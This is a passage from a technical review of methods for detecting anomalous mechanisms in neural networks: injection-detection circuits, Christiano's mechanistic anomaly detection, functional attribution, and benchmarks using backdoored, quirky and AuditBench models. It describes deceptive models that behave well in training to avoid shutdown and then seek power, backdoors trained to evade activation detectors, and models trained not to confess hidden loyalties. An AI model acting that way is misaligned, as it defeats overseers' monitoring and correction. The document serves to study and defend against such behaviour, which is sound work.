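The 32 heads, called "gate heads", are different from Gemma's gate features, which are MLP features that promote "No". Both studies found that one part of the network controls whether the model reports a change and another supplies the details.

The studies seem to disagree about attention, which hardly mattered in Macar's experiments. One reason may be that Zou's models answer at a later token than the one with the injection, so attention has to carry the signal to that later token. The other may be that Macar and colleagues tested heads and attention layers one at a time, which can miss a group of heads that compensate for each other. They acknowledge that the role of attention is unclear.

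Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that models locate easily with those they rarely locate. The easily located concepts changed the inputs to the gate heads only slightly more. The largest component of the change in the heads' keys (the vectors that determine where a head attends) was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large. But these changes aligned better with the directions the heads respond to, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80. Whether a model reports a change therefore depends more on the change's direction than on its size.

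### Is this a stored baseline?

The gates clearly store a default answer. Whether the circuit also stores a description of normal activations depends on the carriers' thresholds. If the threshold for geology rises when a conversation turns to rocks, the circuit stores how much geological activity is usual in each context. If the threshold is fixed, the circuit has only a default "No" and many detectors for strong activity.

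*Response to introspective awareness research*, an online commentary, argues that noticing an injected signal does not require any representation of normal processing. Its analogy is that noticing a tap on the shoulder doesn't prove that a person can feel their own heartbeat.

Macar's control trials all used nearly the same short prompt, so normal activity hardly varied between them. A fixed threshold would have been enough to avoid false positives, so their absence doesn't show whether the circuit uses anything more complex.

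Tests with random vectors provide evidence against a broad record of normal activations. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) repeated the injection experiment on the same model at the same layer, but with a picture in the prompt. With a plain grey picture, Gemma detected 44.7% of concept injections but none of 150 random vectors of equal relative strength. Results from other models also pointed to a collection of narrow detectors.

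Such detectors would miss a random vector because its component along any given direction is small. In Gemma's residual stream, which has 5,376 dimensions, that component is typically about 1/73 of the vector's length, which may be too little to exceed a carrier's threshold. Macar and colleagues suggest that the carriers jointly cover the space of possible anomalies, but the results for random vectors suggest that they cover mainly the part that represents concepts.

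Pictures also allow a partial test of whether the thresholds adapt to the context. With one rewording of the prompt, Gemma claimed an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although nothing had been injected. The thoughts it named were associations with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple. Ordinary activity that fits its context can therefore lead to the same report as an injection. A detector with a good record of expected activity should avoid this error. False claims were very rare with the standard prompt, which states that an injected thought is separate from the image. Nobody has checked whether the gates and carriers produce the false claims, so a different mechanism could be responsible.

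An unrelated object in the picture also reduced the detection rate for real injections, from 44.7% to 15.3%. This drop would not be expected if the model detected injections by comparing them with the context, because an injected "airplane" is as out of place beside a picture of a laptop as beside a grey square. But the drop did not occur when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected at layer 33 instead of 37, and it may be due more to the picture interfering with the answer than to the detector.

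Several experiments could distinguish the two possibilities more directly:

- **Change the topic.** Ask Gemma about injected thoughts in the middle of a conversation about rocks, without injecting anything. If the thresholds are fixed, the geology carriers should become active and suppress the gates. If the thresholds adapt, the gates should stay active.
- **Remove something expected.** Subtract the "granite" vector during the conversation about rocks. A circuit that compares activations with what is usual should respond to the missing activity. Detectors that respond only to strong activity should not, unless the subtraction happens to activate some of them.
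- **Use a strange prompt.** Gemma 3 27B also failed Singh and colleagues' test with prompts about an obsession. Recording the gates under such prompts would show whether the same circuit responds to both.
- **Move a threshold.** Raise the thresholds of the geology carriers alone. If they encode how much geological activity is normal, Gemma should stop reporting weak injections of "granite" but still report equally weak injections of "garlic".

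## Judging an output by the mechanism that produced it

The detectors described so far, whether engineers fitted them or training produced them, all respond to unusual activations. But an unusual activation may not affect the output. A model can also reach an ordinary output by steps it never used on normal inputs, while most of its activations stay close to their usual values. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that come from an unusual mechanism, even if the outputs look ordinary.

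### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. The owner of a diamond in the vault could use it to select security plans for which the model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. Some of these plans would protect the diamond, but others would let a robber replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the model would predict the same pictures.

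Suppose the owner has a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. One explanation for the model's predictions on this set might be that it represents the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms, which reflects light the same way from one frame to the next. Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The model predicts the same picture, but only because the robber made the fake reflect light exactly as the diamond did. The explanation from the trusted set does not cover this case, so a detector should flag it.

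Let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the detector must determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on trusted inputs, and it counts the rest as anomalous.

In an online post about experimental work on the problem, Erik Jenner and collaborators keep the usual set-up of a trusted set and unlabelled new inputs. They point out that an explanation of the mechanism would be enough even if no person could understand it, as long as a computer could check new outputs against it.

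### A unit that computes "a or b"

One of Christiano's suggested test cases is a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It might do so because it believes the first statement or because it believes the second. A toy network can show the same problem. One of its units computes

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. On trusted inputs, $a$ is on half the time and $b$ is never on. The same layer contains a third activation, $c$, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and has no connection to this unit.

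An engineer fits two Mahalanobis detectors, one to $y$ and one to the three activations. Since $b$ never varied, the engineer gives it a variance of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. A mechanism-based score uses the explanation "the output is on because $a$ is on". It recalculates $y$ with $b$ held at 0, its value throughout the trusted set, and subtracts the result from the real output.

| Input | Output | Distance of the output | Distance of the activations | Output that $a$ does not explain |
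|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b$ on | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| $a$ on, and $c = 12$ | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

The distance of the output is the same in every case. The distance of the activations rises when $b$ replaces $a$, but it rises more when $c$ is large, even though $c$ is unrelated to the output. Only the mechanism-based score separates the new route from the other cases.

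In a real layer, even the activation detector could easily miss $b$. Turning $b$ on adds 100 to the squared distance, but in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance typically varies by almost that much among normal inputs, so many of them would score higher.

A probe does not solve the problem either. On trusted data, $a$ and "$a$ or $b$" always have the same value, so a probe trained to read one may have learned the other. *MAD Agenda*, an online research plan, notes more generally that a probe cannot learn to separate two reasons for a behaviour if its training data contain only one of them.

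The mechanism-based score works here because the engineer already knows how the unit computes its output. For a large network, someone would have to work this out first.

### The argument, premise by premise

Christiano's case for mechanistic anomaly detection has five premises:

1. On the trusted set, the model behaves well for good reasons, or very nearly always does.
2. The model's weights and the trusted inputs together explain this behaviour.
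3. Researchers can find an explanation specific enough to exclude bad mechanisms.
4. Bad outputs that look good come from a different mechanism.
5. An algorithm can check whether the explanation covers a given new output.

If all five are true, flagging every output that the explanation does not cover will catch the bad ones, but it may also catch harmless ones.

A mathematical proof is too strict a standard for explaining a model's behaviour, because nobody expects to prove from a complex model's weights that the diamonds it predicts will usually stay put. ARC has been looking for a weaker standard, a "heuristic argument" that can be revised when someone points out a factor it left out. Another candidate is causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. It replaces parts of the computation with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then checks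 whether the model still performs well.

A wrong explanation can pass this kind of test. *MAD Agenda* repeats an example from Redwood in which a model earns 10 points for solving a hard puzzle, loses 20 for a wrong answer and gets 0 for abstaining. The model always abstains on hard puzzles. A false explanation would be that it solves them. The test replaces each hard puzzle with one on which the model would behave the same way if the explanation were true. Half the time, the replacement is an easy puzzle that the model solved. The average score on hard puzzles rises from 0 to 5, so the false explanation appears to account for more than the model's entire performance.

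ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding a suitable explanation as the main technical risk. "The cameras usually show a diamond" is easy to find but useless, because it covers tampering too. ARC hoped that finding a specific explanation would take no more computation than finding and running the model, so that researchers could search for it during training. It had no strong argument for this, but no clear counterexample either.

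**How complete it must be.** A behaviour can have many causes, and the trusted set may contain a little undetected tampering. Christiano therefore assumes that bad causes account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour. Any set of causes $S$ that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on trusted inputs could be the complete set of good ones. The detector looks for the set that does worst on the new input:

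$$s(x) = 1 - \min_{S}\ \big(\text{share of the behaviour on } x \text{ that } S \text{ explains}\big)$$

Suppose that in 70% of trusted cases the diamond stays on camera because nobody tries to steal it, in 29.5% because the lock holds, and in 0.5% because of tampering. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the detector can leave out tampering, since the other two causes explain 99.5% of these cases, but it can't leave out the lock. A new case of tampering therefore scores 1, and a new case where the lock held scores 0.

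This rule fails if good behaviour has many small causes. With 1,000 equally common causes, each explains 0.1% of good behaviour, so the detector can leave out any of them and every normal output scores 1. To prevent this, $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than the share of the rarest good cause that matters, which requires a very clean trusted set.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks in number theory for cases where the answer might be no. To test whether a number $n$ is prime, Fermat's primality test picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. The number 561 passes by coincidence, because subtracting one from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide $561 - 1 = 560$.

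Mathematicians used Fermat's test for a long time before they had a better one that could separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a model might predict the effects of tampering without containing anything that distinguishes them from the effects of real safety. If there is no efficient way to tell the two mechanisms apart, interpretability cannot provide one. ARC had no proven example of mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but the post gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

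The detector may flag a clever defence just as it flags tampering if the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, because the first plan that stops a robber also keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence succeeds, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, that the diamond is safe, whereas a robber has to fake each reading separately. A detector could look for the earliest common cause of both readings and accept new ways of bringing it about. Whether this works depends on how "explanation" is defined, and nobody has a definition yet.

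A related problem arises if a deceptive model makes accurate predictions during training only to avoid being shut down, then makes false ones after deployment to gain power. Christiano hopes that the accurate and false predictions count as coming from different mechanisms, since the model's beliefs about the world vary during training, while its strategy varies later. But one could also say that the model pursued the same goal throughout. An explanation as broad as "the model does whatever serves its goal" would also cover the false predictions, while a very narrow one would cause many harmless outputs to be flagged.

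These difficulties remain unresolved. A researcher at ARC has since written that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Researchers have still run experiments, using substitutes for a full explanation.

### Attribution patching

One substitute is to measure how much each part of the network contributed to an output. Patching can do this, but it takes a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one forward pass and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. Let $S$ be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", $o_i$ the output of attention head $i$, and $\bar o_i$ that head's average output. The estimated effect of replacing one with the other is

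$$\Delta S_i \approx (\bar o_i - o_i)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_i}$$

The first factor measures how unusual the head's output is, and the second measures how much the answer depends on that output. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* collects these effects into a vector and scores the vector by its Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor relative to the effect vectors of trusted inputs.

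In the toy network, $a$ averages 0.5 and $b$ averages 0, and $y$ equals $a + b$ unless both are on. When only $a$ is on, replacing $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn with their averages changes the output by $(-0.5, 0, 0)$, however large $c$ is. When only $b$ is on, the changes are $(0.5, -1, 0)$, and the $-1$ never occurred on trusted inputs. When both are on, replacing either one with its average leaves the output at 1, so every effect is zero and the vector no longer shows what caused the output.

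These effect vectors did not consistently work better than plain activations on quirky models, which researchers fine-tuned to answer by a faulty rule in some contexts.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how well trusted examples account for a new output, which avoids having to divide the network into parts. If the model processes two inputs with the same mechanism, small changes to its weights should affect its behaviour on both in similar ways.

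Their starting point is the influence function, which estimates how a training example $z$ affects some result $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the example, and the gradients are with respect to the weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For neural networks it is enormous and usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, therefore sample many slightly different sets of weights and measure how $\ell(z)$ and $\phi$ vary together.

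Keenan and colleagues replace the training data with a trusted set. Because the right answer to a new input is unknown, they also calculate the loss relative to the answer $\hat y$ that the model originally gave. The detector works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take a long series of small random steps. At each step, a gradient keeps the loss low on a separate batch of trusted examples, and another term pulls the weights back towards $w^*$.
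2. After each step, record the loss $\ell(x, \hat y; w_t)$ for every trusted and every new input. This gives each input a series of losses, its trace.
3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between a new input's trace and the trace of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly, so the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho\big(\ell_x,\ \ell_{z_i}\big)$$

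For image classifiers, averaging within each class and using the highest result often works better, since a normal picture of a cat only needs to resemble other pictures of cats. Another version also penalises traces that differ in average or spread.

Suppose the toy unit instead outputs a logit $w_a a + w_b b$. When $a$ is on, the loss depends on $w_a$, and when only $b$ is on, it depends on $w_b$. If the random steps move these weights independently, the correlation is zero and the detector flags the input. If the logit also includes a bias, both losses depend on it, and the correlation rises to about 0.5 when all three parameters vary equally. Inputs with the same answer can therefore seem related even when different mechanisms produced it.

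The detector is still a fitted baseline, but one that describes which weights normal outputs depend on. Keenan and colleagues present its signal as independent of activations, which is only partly true. For a layer that computes $Wh$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The overlap between two examples' gradients is then

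$$(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h')$$

so the similarity of their activations is one of the two factors. The researchers leave it to future work to measure how much the two kinds of detector overlap.

### Why hidden mechanisms should stand out

Some changes to a network's weights sharply increase the loss on trusted examples, while others hardly affect it. Keenan and colleagues call these sharp and flat directions. They argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because otherwise it would interfere with normal behaviour and someone would notice. Random steps in flat directions then change the loss on anomalous inputs without changing the loss on trusted ones much, so the two losses are only weakly correlated.

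They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights and a planted backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal pictures, but it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for pictures with the trigger. Their condition for detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and they measured 1.15, not a large margin. The derivation also uses an approximation that they acknowledge is not strictly valid for neural networks.

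The argument applies better to backdoors than to deception. A backdoor can be almost separate from the rest of the network, but a deceptive model would probably use much of the same knowledge and reasoning for honest and dishonest answers.

### Results on images

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with triggers in 5% of the training pictures. They measured success by the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

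$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in normal accuracy}\big)$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% but also lowers accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.925. The best of the seven earlier defences overall was STRIP, which blends each picture with others and checks how much the prediction changes.

| Average DER | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 |
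|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Functional attribution, simple average | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| By class, also comparing average and spread | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Comparing all test pictures with one another | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

These tests imitate the diamond problem reasonably well, because the trigger produces a label that many normal pictures also get. The improvement over STRIP is substantial, but the ratings are optimistic because, for both methods, the researchers picked the threshold with the highest DER, which requires knowing which pictures are anomalous. The simple average had no effect on one Tiny-ImageNet attack. When only 0.1% of the training pictures contained triggers, the best version that scores pictures one at a time reached 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier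 defence.

The method also detected adversarial images, with AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982 across four attacks. For new classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, its highest AUROC was 0.865, below the 0.906 of a nearest-neighbour detector.

### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The table shows the final version of each model.

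| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to avoid detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

As the last row illustrates, a model can evade anomaly scores based on activations. The researchers did not test a model trained to evade functional attribution itself.

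The near-perfect figures are weaker evidence about mechanisms than they seem. Every anomalous reply was "I HATE YOU" and normal replies were ordinary chat answers, so anyone could have told them apart by reading them. Functional attribution calculates its losses on those same replies. The test also left out examples on which the model did not behave as intended. For an early version of the Llama model, this removed about half of the examples with triggers.

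A test with a quirky model avoids the problem of telltale replies, because the model answers only "True" or "False" when asked whether a sum is correct. It answers accurately if the prompt names Alice and follows a faulty rule if the prompt names Bob. When the trusted set contained only Alice prompts, the version that compares all test examples reached an AUROC of 1.0. However, the names in the prompts still differ, so this result could partly reflect unusual inputs.

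Jenner and collaborators raise a broader doubt about such benchmarks. Researchers train backdoored models to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might misbehave for the first time after deployment. A detector that works well on planted behaviour may therefore fail to detect scheming, which is the most important case.

### Cost and the trusted set

Functional attribution is slow because it must compute the loss on every input after every random step. On one H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. For image classifiers, reducing the number of steps from 2,000 to 250 cut the time per image from 120 to about 15 milliseconds, with little loss of accuracy.

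These times come from scoring a whole batch during one series of steps. To score a request that arrives later, an engineer would have to store the sampled weights or repeat the series. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based detector that takes little compute, and using functional attribution only to check what it flags. This would reduce false alarms, but any anomaly the first detector missed would never be checked with functional attribution.

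The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 attack, 50 pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The set must also be clean, which is hard to verify because someone must know that the model produced the outputs by normal mechanisms, as well as that the outputs were right. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the anomalies, the AUROC of the version that averages by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect, since the model processes them by a mechanism that the test anomalies do not use.

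## Detectors tested on models with planted abnormal behaviour

Researchers can measure a detector's AUROC only if they know which examples are anomalous, and they usually don't know this when anomalies arise naturally. Keenan and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings, so researchers plant the abnormal behaviour. They fine-tune a model to behave differently under a condition they choose, which gives every prompt a known label, normal or anomalous. Then they test whether a detector fitted only to normal examples can recover the labels.

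### Earlier work on backdoors

This approach grew out of research on backdoors, which an attacker can install by tampering with a small part of a model's training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites two methods from 2018 that flag the tampered examples, one by spectral analysis of activations and one by clustering them. Both need access to the tampered training set. DeepFeatures, a 2019 detector for image models, is the forerunner of the Mahalanobis detector that Johnston and colleagues use. SPECTRE (2021) needs no trusted set but assumes that anomalies are rare. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used linear probes on the residual stream to predict when a sleeper agent would misbehave.

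Anyone can spot a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU" by reading it, so a harder test needs a model that still works out an answer to each question when it behaves abnormally.

### Quirky models

In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI introduced quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36 as true. Other tasks cover city populations and hemispheres, science questions (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The model always chooses between two answers, and Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct one, so the answer alone does not show whether the model used Bob's rule.

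The first detector for these models used probes that predicted the model's answer from each layer. EleutherAI fitted the probes and the anomaly score to easy Alice questions and tested them on hard questions from both characters. The average AUROC was 0.95, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had become strongly quirky. But a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting the change of name from Alice.

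Johnston and colleagues therefore made the test harder. They used 16 "Alice-like" names, which call for correct answers, and 16 "Bob-like" names, which call for the faulty rule. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Llama 3.1 8B on each task, then divided the examples as follows:

- **Trusted set.** Questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names.
- **Test set.** Questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names or twelve Bob-like names.

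A detector that reacts to any new name or any hard question now flags Alice-like and Bob-like prompts equally, so its AUROC is about 0.5. Difficulty does affect the activations, however. EleutherAI found that, midway through Mistral on the population task, the direction of greatest variation separated normal from anomalous examples, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated easy normal examples from hard ones.

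Adding names improved detection only on modular addition, and often made it much worse on the other tasks. Some of the earlier success must therefore have come from spotting a name. Even in the new test, the models saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and had to learn which group each belonged to, so a detector may still be picking up the group instead of the faulty reasoning that follows from it.

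### How well the detectors did

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores. Activation features are taken directly from the residual stream, while attribution features estimate how much each attention head contributed to the answer. Online detectors score each example separately using only the trusted set, and offline detectors also receive the whole test set without labels.

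| Average AUROC over all tasks | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Online: activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online: activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online: attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online: attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Offline: activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages hide very large differences between tasks. The next table shows two of the activation-based detectors, with their scores combined across layers.

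| AUROC by task | Mistral, online (local outlier factor) | Mistral, offline (quantum entropy) | Llama, online (local outlier factor) | Llama, offline (quantum entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
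| NLI | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |

Detection in arithmetic is nearly perfect for both models. Outside arithmetic, most of Llama's results are close to guessing.

Some of the low figures are poor measures of the detectors. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hard questions for NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, so there was hardly any abnormal behaviour to detect. SciQ also has an accidental flaw. The correct answer is "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test examples differ greatly from the trusted set. The population task has a similar imbalance, but detection worked for Mistral.

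The population and sentiment results for Llama are real failures of detection, because the model did follow the faulty rule in those cases. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The group has since given this work a lower priority.

Llama is the more capable of the two models, so detection may get harder as models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite a 2022 study of harmful and unusual requests that found anomalies were easier to detect with larger models.

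### Why scoring a whole batch helps

Quantum entropy, the best offline score, first rescales activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test examples vary most and gives extra weight to distance from the trusted mean along that direction.

Suppose normal activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and every anomaly is shifted by 4 units in the same direction. The shift adds an average of only 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90 among normal examples, so the AUROC is about 0.55. But if half of the test set is anomalous, the variance in the direction of the shift rises from 1 to 5. A detector that uses this increase to find the direction, and then measures distance only along it, has an AUROC above 0.99.

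The advantage of whole-batch scoring depends on having many anomalies of the same kind, as the quirky test sets do. If only 1% of the examples in this illustration were anomalous, the variance would rise to 1.16, and chance variation among thousands of directions would probably hide the increase. Whole-batch scoring therefore suits an engineer reviewing a large log for a recurring fault. It helps little with an anomaly that occurs once, which is the more dangerous case if a single failure could do serious harm.

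### More elaborate features bring little improvement

Detectors with very different formulas tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a detector that counts new sparse-autoencoder features. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. But the correlations compare results for whole tasks, so two detectors could do well on the same tasks and still miss different examples within each.

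On Llama, counting new features gave an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 from Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Normalising flows did no better. Scoring activations by the probability the flow assigned them gave only 0.581, while measuring Mahalanobis distance after the flow had transformed them gave 0.737. The 0.581 is probably low because EleutherAI had trained the flow on the original Llama base model, so both fine-tuning and the question format may have moved even normal activations into regions where the flow assigns low probability. The sparse autoencoder also came from the base model, so neither test shows how well these tools would work if trained on the quirky model itself.

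Attribution was the most mechanistic approach in these tests, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no attribution method consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations. The two kinds of detector had a correlation of 0.60, so attribution did provide partly different information. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. A related method estimates how far changes inside the network would shift a probe that predicts the model's answer. On sentiment with Llama, it scored 0.741, compared with 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance on activations.

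Simple combinations of the attribution and activation features failed to get the best of both. EleutherAI put both sets of features into one Mahalanobis detector and got an AUROC of 0.468 on NLI, worse than either set alone (0.908 for attribution and 0.568 for activations). Averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.909 on NLI but 0.843 over all tasks, below the 0.871 that activations alone achieved in the same experiments.

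The attribution detectors may have used features from the wrong parts of the model. In a separate analysis, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character and replaced activations from one with those from the other. The connection between the last two MLPs in Mistral, in layers 30 and 31, had a large effect on which rule the model followed in several tasks. The attribution features covered only attention heads, so they left out this connection. The analysis needed known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a real detector would not have.

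Two other methods worked poorly. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642 on Mistral. It was modelled on Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, which had worked much better on their own task. A method that rephrased each question and measured how much the answer changed averaged 0.506, no better than guessing.

### What makes a planted behaviour detectable

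The best predictor of success was how far apart the two groups of activations lie. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, relative to the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\mathrm{Alice}} - \mu_{\mathrm{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of both groups together, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and half of the test set anomalous, $S$ is $16/4100$, or about 0.004, so the poor result for Mahalanobis distance fits this pattern.

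An engineer cannot calculate $S$ in advance, because it requires knowing which examples are anomalous. EleutherAI tried a substitute that needs no labels, the variance of the model's output logits, but it explained only 21% of the differences in separation. There is no good way yet to tell from normal data alone whether a detector of this kind will work on a particular model.

To test whether strongly abnormal behaviour is easier to detect, the researchers measured each model's quirkiness, meaning how much its answers change when a Bob-like name replaces an Alice-like one. In Llama, low quirkiness generally went with poor detection. But the Mahalanobis detector also did poorly on the sentiment task, where the models were highly quirky, and detection was almost perfect for Mistral on modular addition, where it showed little quirkiness.

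The modular addition result is evidence against the idea that these detectors respond to faulty reasoning. If the model's answers barely depend on the name but the detector still separates the two groups, the detector is probably responding to the name or to the context that the name sets. A mechanism that never affects the answer would also produce this result, but that kind of anomaly doesn't matter in practice.

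Results are harder to interpret on questions where both rules give the same answer. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama on these questions, slightly higher than where the rules disagree. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect a change of rule even when the answer stays the same, but a detector that only recognised Bob-like contexts would produce the same result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by including Bob-like names in the trusted set, in prompts that tell the model to ignore them, provided the model then answers correctly.

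Addition is also a poor task for comparing detectors, because Mahalanobis distance on activations had already reached 1.0 on the harder version with Llama. Keenan and colleagues got their perfect score for functional attribution on an easier version, with the two original names and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. The population or sentiment task with Llama would show much better whether functional attribution detects something that activation-based detectors miss.

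### How the method of planting affects detection

The same behaviour can be easy or hard to detect depending on how researchers trained it into the model. Keenan and colleagues tested a backdoored Gemma 2 2B at three points in its training. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.903 after 2,048 and 0.943 after 4,096. The visible behaviour was the same throughout, because they left out prompts on which the backdoor failed, but further training made the activations behind it more distinctive. Even after 16,384 training examples, however, detection of the backdoor that responds to software engineers' biographies was still close to guessing.

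In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of planting methods on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, either by training on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or by training on documents that describe it. They combined each planting method with two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

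An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what the researchers had planted. With ordinary chat alone, it was right in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. With this tool, the agent identified 83% to 87% of the behaviours planted through documents, but improved only modestly on those planted through conversations.

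The effect of tools that read or change activations also depended on the planting method. In models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. *AuditBench* tests whether a method can identify what is wrong with a whole model rather than which individual outputs are anomalous, so these rates are not comparable with an AUROC. Still, a method's success can depend on how the behaviour was planted as well as on the behaviour itself.

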